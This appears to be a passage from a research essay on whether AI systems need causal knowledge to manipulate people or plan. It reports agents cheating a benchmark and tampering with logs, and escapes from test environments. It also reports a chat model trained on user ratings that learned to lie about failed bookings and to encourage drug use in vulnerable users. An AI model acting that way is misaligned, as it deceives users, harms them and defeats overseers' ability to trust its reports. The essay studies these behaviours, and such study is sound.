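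Forecasts can be valuable even within these limits. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. Each algorithm produced large benefits at no net cost to the government. They see this as a reason to develop and test more such algorithms, not necessarily to expand the ones they studied right away.

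### Why buyers might prefer agents

Someone who buys a forecast still has to decide what to do and then do it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that tool AIs will therefore lose to agents in the market. A person who has to approve every step becomes the slowest and most expensive part of the process, so a firm that lets its system act has an advantage over one that doesn't.

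Gwern also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools. Learning and reasoning involve choices, such as which data to study, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. A system that has learned to act well can apply the same skill to these choices, while a pure predictor has to rely on its designers' choices.

This part of the argument is harder to assess. Today's agents run on language models that gained much of their ability by predicting fixed collections of text, so a tool can become quite capable without choosing its own data. The commercial part of the argument doesn't depend on agents being more intelligent than tools, since an agent that is no more intelligent still saves its owner labour. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also says that AI companies are trying to build agents because users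 want them and it makes business sense.

Recent adoption figures partly support this. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Among respondents whose organisations use AI, 60% expected their organisation to spend more on it over the next year.

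Chatbots are still more common than agents, with 47% of respondents saying their organisation was scaling chatbots across the enterprise and about 20% saying the same of agents. Profits have not followed adoption so far. Thirty-seven per cent of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as the year before.

The survey also identifies 6% of respondents as "high performers", who credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit. In most business functions, they were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents. A board that bought agents because of this correlation might be repeating the helpline mistake. Nearly three quarters of the high performers had also fundamentally redesigned how their organisations work, compared with a quarter of the others. Good management could explain both the agents and the profits.

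These figures can't show how the systems work internally. The survey defines an agent as a system based on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model, such as a language model) that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on its own. Under this definition, a company would give the same answer whether its agents worked out the effects of each step or followed routines memorised from text. Sales are evidence of what buyers hoped a system would do, but buyers may not know or care how it works.

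Investment in companies that build "world models" would be just as ambiguous. In the industry, the term often means a system that predicts or generates how a scene will change, sometimes in response to a user's actions. A system that responds correctly to actions must have learned something about interventions in that kind of scene. But it could accurately show how a stack of boxes falls without having learned anything about why customers leave a phone company.

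### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires robustness in high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. Under Article 15, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise in their surroundings or from their interactions with people.

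These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 15's robustness requirement is much looser than the one in Richens and Everitt's theorem. It doesn't specify which changes a system must withstand or how close to the best possible performance it must stay, and it mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. A scan classifier might therefore comply by passing images from an unfamiliar scanner to a radiologist, without adapting to the new scanner. It would need only correlations to recognise that those images were unusual.

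The article's rule on feedback loops comes closer to requiring causal knowledge. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. The forecaster whose public predictions raised a company's profits, and which then learned from those profits, had such a loop. To find such a loop, someone has to ask what the data would have looked like if the system had given a different output.

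The developer can be that someone, and could then use random erasures like those of the counterfactual oracle. The system itself can remain correlational if withholding its output does no serious harm. The clause also has a gap, because it covers only systems that keep learning. It wouldn't have applied to the cancer centre's original model, which never changed after deployment, even though acting on that model's forecasts led to deaths.

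### How much causal knowledge this demand calls for

Buyers seem to want AI systems that can act more than they want robust ones. The clearest growth in the McKinsey survey is in the use of agents at large companies. The survey's list of risks that organisations might be working to reduce includes inaccuracy and unauthorised actions, but has no separate entry for systems that fail when conditions change. Customers may take robustness for granted and count such failures as inaccuracy. Even so, the survey gives little reason to think that customers would pay extra for systems that perform well when conditions change severely. In Europe, the pressure for robustness comes at least partly from the law, but developers can comply in several ways without a causal model.

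Choosing actions well usually takes some causal knowledge, but often very little. An uplift model estimates how one offer affects one decision by one company's customers. It doesn't represent why they respond, and it isn't robust. If a rival announced the same discount a week after the company's pilot, the model would keep recommending an offer that no longer worked, and the company would have to run another experiment.

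Broader causal knowledge becomes useful when one product has to serve many customers with different goals and circumstances. The developer of a general-purpose agent can't run a pilot or retrain it for every customer, so the agent has to predict the effects of unfamiliar actions from what it already knows. This is close to the setting in which Richens and colleagues proved that an agent must encode a model of its environment, although no real agent is likely to meet their conditions exactly. The demand for generality is therefore a stronger reason to give systems broad causal knowledge than the demand for robustness, which the original argument relies on. It is also a bigger problem for the safety proposal, because many of the tasks companies want to hand over, such as sales and customer service, depend on knowing how people respond.

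A buyer can often avoid this by choosing narrower products. The phone company could use a fault predictor, a separate uplift model for discounts and a person to decide between them. Neither system would need much knowledge, and the company could test each one. But it would have to pay for several products and for someone's time, costs that general agents are meant to remove.

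## Whether manipulation and instrumental planning need causal knowledge

A news site tests two headlines for the same article, one plain and one alarming, by showing each to 1,000 readers chosen at random. Fifty readers click on the plain headline and 80 on the alarming one, so a simple program shows everyone the alarming one from then on. The program stores a few counts and contains nothing about readers or their feelings. But if the alarming headline gets more clicks because it frightens people, the program will keep frightening the site's visitors.

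This is an awkward case for the premise that deliberate manipulation and instrumental planning need causal knowledge. The program has a little causal knowledge. Because it assigned headlines at random, each trial was a small intervention, and the three-percentage-point difference is the effect of the headline on clicks. But this is a single fact, with no explanation of the effect, and the only way to withhold it would be to stop the program from counting clicks. Whether the program manipulates anyone depends on how manipulation is defined.

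### Incentives, intentions and manipulation

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) treats an incentive as a feature of the task. Its example is a system that recommends posts and scores a point for each click. In the paper's diagram, an arrow runs from the user's original opinions to the system's model of those opinions, and another from the model to the choice of posts. The posts affect clicks directly, since people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions, which then influence clicks.

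The system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if its score under every optimal policy depends on its effect on X. Formally, given what the system observes,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

Here U is the score, X_d is the value X would take under another decision d, and U(X_d) is the score if the system acts as usual but X takes that value. Suppose the alarming headline gains all its extra clicks through fear. If readers saw it but were only as frightened as the plain headline would make them, 5% would click instead of 8%. The task therefore contains an incentive to control readers' fear.

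Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X exactly when arrows lead from the decision to X and from X to the score. This holds for the user's influenced opinions but not for the original ones, which the system cannot change. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is. To remove the incentive, they suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, which is close to the path-specific objectives described earlier.

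None of this depends on what the system knows, but intention does, at least in one of the two versions that Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. The basic idea is that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends the payment. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

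*Subjective* intention applies this test within the agent's own causal model. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome in this sense only if its decision causes the outcome in that model. The premise is therefore true by definition for subjective intention, although the agent's model may be wrong. *Behavioural* intention applies the test in the real environment, by fixing the outcome there and checking whether the agent changes what it does.

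The two versions classify the headline program differently. Suppose a frightening event elsewhere leaves all readers equally afraid, so that 8% click on either headline. If the program keeps running trials, the results will show that the plain headline now does just as well, and the program may switch to it. Under the behavioural test, but not the subjective one, it would then count as having intended to frighten readers, although fear appears nowhere in the program. Ward and colleagues prove that the two tests agree for an agent that acts optimally under every intervention and departs from its usual behaviour whenever an alternative is at least as good. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent that robust must encode a causal model. The headline program isn't robust, since it goes on showing the alarming headline until new trials correct it.

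Manipulation is harder to define. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find no agreed definition and describe four elements that definitions draw on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They count a system as having intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The headline program has an incentive to influence readers, who probably don't know about the test, but it does no such reasoning. It is therefore not manipulative under a definition that requires intent. Without that requirement, it would count as manipulative if the fear is harmful, but so would a system that did something harmful once by accident while exploring.

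Defining manipulation by covertness has its own problems. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective they cannot see. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. As for harm, Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Judging this requires counterfactual reasoning, Pearl's third level, so a correlational system could harm people without being able to work out that it had.

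Carroll and colleagues also describe a narrow version of the proposal to withhold causal knowledge, in which designers would train a system with a deliberately inaccurate causal model. In that model, the system's outputs have no effect on certain parts of the user's state. The incentive to change those parts would still exist, but the system would not be trained to act on it.

### Predictors that change what they predict

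Changing the training method can lead a system to act on an incentive that it did not act on before. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the distribution of a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. For example, a recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning more about its users, but also by making them more predictable or driving away the unpredictable ones.

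Their simplest test uses a predictor that takes no inputs and consists of two numbers, its forecasts for two random quantities. Both quantities average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But whenever the second forecast is above 0.5, the first quantity stops varying in the next round. A second forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes the first quantity perfectly predictable in the next.

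Predictors almost never exploited this under ordinary training, which adjusts the forecasts to reduce the current error. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many predictors in parallel, regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and randomly varies settings such as how fast they learn. They kept the same measure of error. In large populations, the predictors often adopted the bad forecast, because those that happened to make it had an easier quantity to predict and scored well.

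Two numbers are too few to encode a causal model of anything. The predictors came to control their environment because an outside process compared the results of different forecasts and copied the predictors that did best.

In a second test, a lack of causal knowledge seems to have caused the unwanted behaviour. An agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate, which loses it half a point now and gains it a point in the next round. The designers set it to maximise only its score in the current round, so it should never cooperate. But in three of five runs, an agent trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. These runs involved no selection between agents.

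Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation. An agent that usually cooperates has usually cooperated in the previous round, so the extra point tends to arrive when it is cooperating again. The method therefore credits the current action with a benefit that the previous action caused. An agent that knew which action produced the point would have stopped cooperating, as its designers wanted.

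The researchers also simulated a news site. Showing an article to a user increased that type of user's interest in the topic and changed how likely that type was to return. In 20 trials, groups of 20 recommenders learned to predict clicks, with or without population-based training. Recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner, but their users' interests changed faster and further, and their mix of users also changed faster. Population-based training produced more change than ordinary training only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and it produced less change at lower accuracy. Since the researchers built the shifts into the simulation, the results show that selection can amplify such shifts but not how large they are on real sites.

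In the two simple tests, the researchers rotated the learners between copies of the environment, so that each left the benefits of its behaviour to another learner. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training, but it did not work well on the simulated news site. Companies may apply similar pressure without population-based training. Carroll and colleagues suggest that repeatedly retraining and tuning a recommender could favour long-term manipulative strategies if these raise profits, even when each version learns only to predict short-term results.

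### Models that learn which users to mislead

Selection by user approval can have more targeted effects. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained chat model, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The 28 scenarios included therapy-like chats, travel bookings, political questions and advice about risky behaviour. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users, and training made its well-rated answers more likely.

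In the booking scenarios, the model's booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

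In the therapy scenarios, the researchers made only some users respond well to harmful encouragement. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encourage their harmful behaviour, such as drug use, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This combination earns the best ratings, because giving the harmful answer to everyone would lose the approval of the other 98%. The model still picked out these users when their descriptions didn't say they were gullible. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored about the same as before training.

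The users in this experiment were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers. They also tried training the model for results up to ten steps ahead, but this did not noticeably increase the harm, which they attribute to unstable training. The experiment is therefore evidence of targeted influence over one or two exchanges, not of long-term planning.

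The experiment also doesn't show whether the model needed causal knowledge. Llama had already learned a lot about people from text. But the training resembled the headline trials because it tried different answers on different users and kept the ones they approved of. An association between a kind of user, a kind of answer and a good rating could be enough to produce the targeting.

When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's well-being and was often willing to manipulate users for their supposed benefit. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so the apparent intent may not be real.

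### What causal knowledge adds

Trial and error needs a lot of data and works only where someone can try more than once. The news site would need another thousand readers to test a third headline. A company trying to talk a particular regulator into approving a merger might have only one chance. But a system that knew fear makes people click could write an alarming headline on a new subject and expect it to work the first time.

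The number of trials needed grows quickly when a plan has several steps. A campaign that sends each person five messages, each chosen from ten options, has 100,000 possible sequences, and testing each sequence on 1,000 people would take 100 million people. But if a person's response depends only on the message and on which of three moods they are in, there are 30 combinations to measure, which would take 30,000 trials at 1,000 per combination. A system that had learned how each message changes each mood could calculate the best sequence and reuse that knowledge for a different goal.

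Ward and colleagues tested multi-step planning in the language model GPT-4 with a small example. They instructed it to make a user say "banana" and told it that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, then asked about the fruit after the user mentioned a monkey. By the behavioural test, it intended both steps. But the instructions supplied the causal link between the steps, so the result is evidence that GPT-4 could use a causal fact, not that it could have discovered one.

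Their test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. A simpler explanation is that the added sentence named the explosive and so changed how the model treated the request.

In experiments, current models have influenced strangers more than skilled human persuaders did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, AI systems and human persuaders argued by text for positions on British policy. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement with their position by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. The AI systems raised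 it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The AI systems had no chance to practise on the people they persuaded, so this is a modest case of influence in a new situation. It may not reflect a deep understanding of those people. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and were almost instant. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the advantage came from supplying more information faster. A system might do this by imitating the many arguments in its training text.

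These results are also weaker evidence about manipulation than about persuasion, because information can persuade people without bypassing their judgement. The researchers chose the goal and the strategy, so the experiments measured what the systems can do when told to persuade, not whether they would try to persuade people without being told.

Stronger evidence of unprompted instrumental behaviour comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, over several days. Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the investigation, reports in a summary of the same title that about 1,200 agents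 in separate test environments used the board. Within four hours, they had developed a way of cheating that worked throughout the benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

Tampering with a log is useful only as a means to something else, in this case apparently a better score. It also takes some knowledge of how the scoring program responds to changes, though little knowledge of people. But the agents had time for many attempts and could share what they learned, so they may have learned to do this largely by trial and error. The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which was too little time to trace the behaviour to particular parts of the agents' training.

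There have been other incidents of this kind. METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, including escapes from test environments, invented results and actions that users did not want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These cases don't show how often agents behave this way. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse their training data to find the causes.

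### Causal knowledge and selection compared

These cases differ in what the system knows about causes and in whether anyone trained or chose it for the results of its outputs.

| | No outcome-based selection | Outcome-based selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Little or no causal knowledge** | Steering is unlikely, except by accident. Evidence: the ordinary predictors in Krueger and colleagues' simplest test | Steering occurs where many trials are possible. Evidence: Krueger and colleagues' simulations |
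| **Substantial causal knowledge** | The system could help someone else to plan, but may have no tendency to steer. Mostly argument | Targeted influence and instrumental behaviour both occur. Evidence: Williams and colleagues' simulated users and the Hugging Face incident |

The headline program belongs in the top right cell, as does much uplift modelling, since it relies on trial results. If a company withheld causal knowledge from its systems but still selected them by the clicks or sales they produced, they would stay in this cell. They might be unable to intend manipulation in the subjective sense, but they could still learn to exploit people.

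Systems in the top left cell are safer but not harmless. The cancer centre's predictor was one of them, and patients died because of how doctors used its forecasts.

There is little evidence for the bottom left cell because nearly all widely used language models have had some training on human approval or task results. A model trained only to predict text would come closer, but Carroll and colleagues point out that it could still imitate manipulation from novels or online text. The proposed Scientist AI design is meant to keep a system in this cell by training it without rewards for the consequences of its answers.

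Williams and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect support for that idea. Before the feedback training, Llama's behavior was almost entirely acceptable in most of the scenarios. A few rounds of training on ratings then made it deceptive or manipulative, although they probably taught it little new about people. The comparison is imperfect because Llama's earlier safety training had already selected for acceptable answers. Still, it suggests that selection contributed more to the harm than knowledge did, as with the predictors made of two numbers.

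None of these experiments varied the systems' causal knowledge while keeping selection the same. The case that such knowledge makes manipulation more dangerous therefore depends mainly on the argument about untried situations and long plans. The Hugging Face agents fit that argument, but they had also received outcome-based training, so the incident cannot show how much their causal knowledge contributed.

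## Whether causal knowledge can be separated from planning

The demand for robustness would be much less of a problem for safety if a system could hold causal knowledge without planning. Whether it can depends on how much someone must add to a causal model to turn it into a planner, and on who can add it.

### A model, a goal and a search

A planner needs a model that predicts what would happen if we took a given action, a goal for ranking the predictions, and a search that selects which actions to evaluate. Suppose the phone company has a causal model that forecasts how many customers would leave under any combination of ten yes-or-no choices, such as repairing old lines, offering a discount or closing the helpline. A programmer can write a short loop that runs the model on all 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations and keeps the one with the lowest forecast. At 1,000 forecasts a second, the loop finishes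 in about a second.

Suppose one of the levers hides the page where customers cancel their contracts. If the model correctly forecasts that fewer customers would leave, the loop may well select that lever. The harm comes from combining a model that makes accurate forecasts, a loop that compares numbers, and a goal that counts only departures.

If the same loop were built around a correlational system, it would repeat the manager's mistake and close the helpline. Without any model, the company would have to test the combinations on 1,024 groups of real customers, some of whom would complain.

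With 40 levers, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, which the loop would take 35 years to check. If each lever had the same effect regardless of how the others were set, 41 questions would be enough, one with every lever off and one for each lever on its own. But levers often interact. A loyalty scheme does nothing if customers haven't heard of it, and advertising a scheme does nothing if it doesn't exist, so a search that tries one lever at a time would reject both. Finding good combinations without checking them all is a further ability, and a system can have an excellent causal model without it.

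### Three meanings of separation

*Separation by component* means that the goal and the search are outside the model, in other software or in a person's head. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines world models this way. In its notation, the reward and the rule for choosing actions use the model's answers but are not part of the model. Its example is a weather emulator, which can simulate many steps ahead without containing a planner. The Scientist AI design, with its auditable scaffold, also relies on this kind of separation.

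*Separation by disposition* means that a system looks for plans only when asked, even if it can plan very well. A language model could have this property with its causal knowledge and its ability to search for plans in the same network, so a diagram of its components wouldn't show whether it did.

*Separation against a determined user* is much stricter. It requires that no one with access to the system can turn it into a planner by writing a loop, training it further or giving it information it lacks. The phone company's model is separate from planning by component and by disposition, but a programmer could still turn it into a planner in an afternoon.

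### From watching videos to moving a robot arm

Robotics has the clearest experiments on this conversion. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict an abstract description of what was missing. The network had no robot to control and no record of anyone's commands. *V-JEPA 2* points out that these predictions did not directly account for the effects of an agent's actions.

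They then froze this network and trained a second one on top of it to predict how the scene would change after a given movement of a robot arm. The training data was less than 62 hours of video of an arm remotely operated by people. It included both successful and failed attempts, and wasn't labeled with the outcome or the operator's goal. There were about 16,000 hours of ordinary video for every hour of robot data.

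The goal was a photograph of the desired result. At each step, the search generated random sequences of movements, used the model to predict where each would lead, and measured how far each prediction was from the photograph. It then generated new sequences similar to the best ones and repeated the process several times. The robot made the first movement of the best sequence, took a new image and replanned. The search method, called the cross-entropy method, dates from 1997.

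Assran and colleagues tested the system in two labs that did not appear in the robot data and made ten attempts at each task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot behaviour.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planning | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
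| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The samples are small, but the advantage over imitation is large on most tasks that involve grasping. A modest amount of robot data and a standard search method were enough to make a passive video model useful for planning.

The experiment is less clear evidence that knowledge alone is nearly enough for planning. The 62 hours of robot data taught the system what its own movements do, which is causal knowledge that the passive network didn't have. People also did some of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied photographs of the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, and the system switched between them on a fixed schedule. In one lab's tests, the search looked only one movement ahead. The system was therefore close to a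 next-step agent with a human-made list of steps. Assran and colleagues say that without the intermediate photographs, the tasks would require longer-range planning, which is difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

### What a video model has to learn before it can plan

In *Most of the Way There*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much a passive model lacks. They froze a video generator with 33 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and trained a small addition, equal to 0.34% of its size, on about 65 hours of robot video. They then scored the resulting model's predictions out of 100 by comparing them with recordings of what real robots did after the same commands.

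The original generator scored 24. Further training on robot videos without the commands raised this to 39, and including the commands raised it to 53. Two changes to the training and to how the model carries information from one clip to the next brought it to 63. The gain from the commands suggests that the original generator could produce realistic scenes but could not predict which scene would follow a given action. On the official test, the finished model outscored models trained on tens of thousands of hours of video, but its scores fell from above 70 on ordinary clips to about 55 on long ones.

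Wang and colleagues built only a model, with no search or goal. A search would also demand more of the model than forecasting does. Suppose all 1,024 of the phone company's combinations would really leave departures at 14%, and each forecast has a random error of about one percentage point. The loop picks the lowest forecast, which will typically be below 11% because picking the lowest selects for large underestimates. It will then recommend a combination that has no advantage.

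Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, studied a related failure. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot pushes an object that may be hidden from view. Two pushes can produce nearly identical images although only one moves the object. A model trained to predict images may treat the two pushes as equivalent, but a planner needs to tell them apart.

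A model trained to separate actions with different outcomes, even when the images looked alike, succeeded 75% of the time on the pushing task, compared with 65% for the best rival. In a maze with identical-looking corridors, it succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 67%. In a simulated kitchen, the share of failures in which the planner chose a plan with a high predicted value but a poor real one fell from 18% to 10%. The training used outcome labels from the simulator, which a real robot would have to get some other way. The result shows that a model can forecast well and still lack causal knowledge that matters for planning.

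Some models can turn a desired outcome into an action without a search loop that compares alternatives. In *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling*, Alzayer, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a video model on 15 hours of data. If a user specifies how the robot moves, the model predicts what happens to the objects around it. If the user specifies how an object should move, the same model generates a robot motion to achieve it.

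Using a network in reverse, to find an action from a desired outcome, makes separation by component harder to maintain because the same network both answers "what if?" questions and proposes actions. Reverse use also requires causal knowledge. At the phone company, 82% of the customers who stay never called the helpline, compared with 76% of all customers. Using a correlational predictor in reverse would therefore produce a recommendation to prevent calls, which would not help the company keep customers.

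### How much depends on the search

In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) tested what a separate video model adds to an agent that can already plan in words. The agent used Gemini 3.0 Flash, a commercial model that handles images and text, to propose robot movements. In the full system, the video model predicted the result of each proposal, and Gemini used the predictions to correct obvious mistakes and choose the best of several similar movements. For comparison, the researchers had the agent carry out its proposals directly, without the video model.

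| Situation | Success without the video model | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks in a new combination | 42% | 72% |
| Familiar tasks with objects in new places | 38% | 82% |
| New tasks in simulation | 40% | 78% |
| New tasks on a real robot | 10% | 65% |

The real robot had to put a can in a basket. Before the test, the researchers had trained the video model further on ten failed attempts. The model predicted that the can would hit the rim of the basket, so the agent raised the gripper. The last row covers only 40 attempts with each version, but the difference is large.

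In this system, the general-purpose model supplied the search and evaluated progress towards the goal, but it lacked precise knowledge of physical effects. Withholding that knowledge made the agent much worse, but it could still plan and succeeded in about 40% of the simulated attempts.

The quality of the search also mattered. Zhang and colleagues gave an older planning method perfect predictions from the simulator and had the same Gemini model judge the results. With 16 sampled plans per decision, the older method succeeded 46% of the time on familiar tasks in a new combination and 50% of the time with objects in new places. With six samples and an imperfect learned model, the new system succeeded 72% and 82% of the time. But on the new tasks in simulation, the two were almost equal, at 76% and 78%.

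The new system does better because Gemini's corrections bring the plan close to a good one before the final stage, which then only has to compare points on a small grid. A small grid helps because the error due to the grid's spacing shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of candidates and d is the number of quantities to choose. Halving the error takes 8 times as many candidates with three quantities and 128 times as many with seven. Even with a single predicted outcome followed by a correction, the system reached 58% success on the combined tasks.

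### Building the search into the system

A developer can also use reinforcement learning to turn a model's knowledge into skilled action. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports an example with a robot. The robot's controller first learned by imitating 40 to 200 demonstrations of each task, and succeeded in 43% of attempts across four tasks. After reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model, it succeeded in 75%. Its success rate rose from 22% to 68% on the task involving a laptop, and from 33% to 83% on the one involving a cup.

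Here much of the search happened during training, and its results ended up in the controller. Like the clerk with the engineer's manual, the controller can act well without searching, so the absence of a search loop in a finished product proves little. Training also makes the conversion harder to reverse, because a developer can't simply delete the changes reinforcement learning has made throughout a network, the way the phone company can delete its loop to get a forecaster back.

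The experiment involved short physical tasks, so it doesn't show that the same training turns a language model into an agent that pursues a goal for days. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did persist for days, but nobody compared them with otherwise identical models without outcome-based training.

### Removing knowledge of one subject

If adding a search is this easy, a developer might try to limit the knowledge the search can use. Removing all causal knowledge would ruin a general-purpose system, but removing one dangerous subject might not. Developers can filter the subject out of the training data or try *unlearning*, which alters a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never learned the subject.

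In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested both on biological knowledge that could be relevant to weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. A program searched each document for suspicious terms. In the strictest version, it discarded every document with at least two of them, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones.

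The test of the models' knowledge was a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless topics related to the dangerous ones. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to assess each possible answer separately. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

The removal was hard to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing kind of text, over 10,000 steps, and the models still showed substantial resistance to learning it. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of text on a forbidden subject. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. This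 suggests that circuit breaking had left the knowledge in the network, whereas filtering had kept most of it out.

The attack took only about 17 hours on two powerful processors, so an attacker could easily run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing time. They studied only fairly small models and tested factual recall, not the ability to carry out a biological project.

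Supplying the missing facts in the prompt largely defeated the filtering. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had read the summary of a scientific paper. With the summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so combining the two methods protected against more kinds of attack than either alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the summary.

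O'Brien and colleagues note that a user who can find the missing information could also read it without the model's help, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring for planning, because someone who typed in the effects of 40 levers and their interactions would already have all the facts but could still need help finding the best combination. Filtering removes facts the system would have recalled but leaves its ability to reason about facts it is given. A company that controls access to its model can benefit from this by giving only trusted users a database of the missing facts.

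O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Knowledge of how people react to flattery, fear or pressure is spread across novels, complaints and everyday conversation. Filtering it all out would leave little text to learn from, which is a serious obstacle to Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal for systems without models of people. A disposition to plan looks more like a general tendency than a set of facts, so filtering may not remove that either.

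O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately incorrect biology to the training data and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps by making the models more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing. This suggests that false beliefs are hard to implant by adding text, but it doesn't rule out the inaccurate causal models that Carroll and colleagues discussed, which would misrepresent only the effects of a system's own outputs.

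### A separate faculty or a missing loop

Chu and colleagues define causal knowledge and planning as distinct faculties. The opposing view is that any good causal model needs only an added loop to become a planner. Theorem 3 of Richens and Everitt, which derives the best policy from a complete causal model, seems to support this view.

The theorem shows that the model contains enough information, but not that anyone can do the calculation in a reasonable time. With 40 interacting levers, the obvious loop would take decades. The robot experiments also show how much a planner may need besides a model, including intermediate goals and a good way of choosing what to try. The word "only" is therefore too strong for long or complicated plans. The distinct-faculties view is also right that a forecast contains no preference, since the phone company's model could be used to raise departures as easily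 as to lower them.

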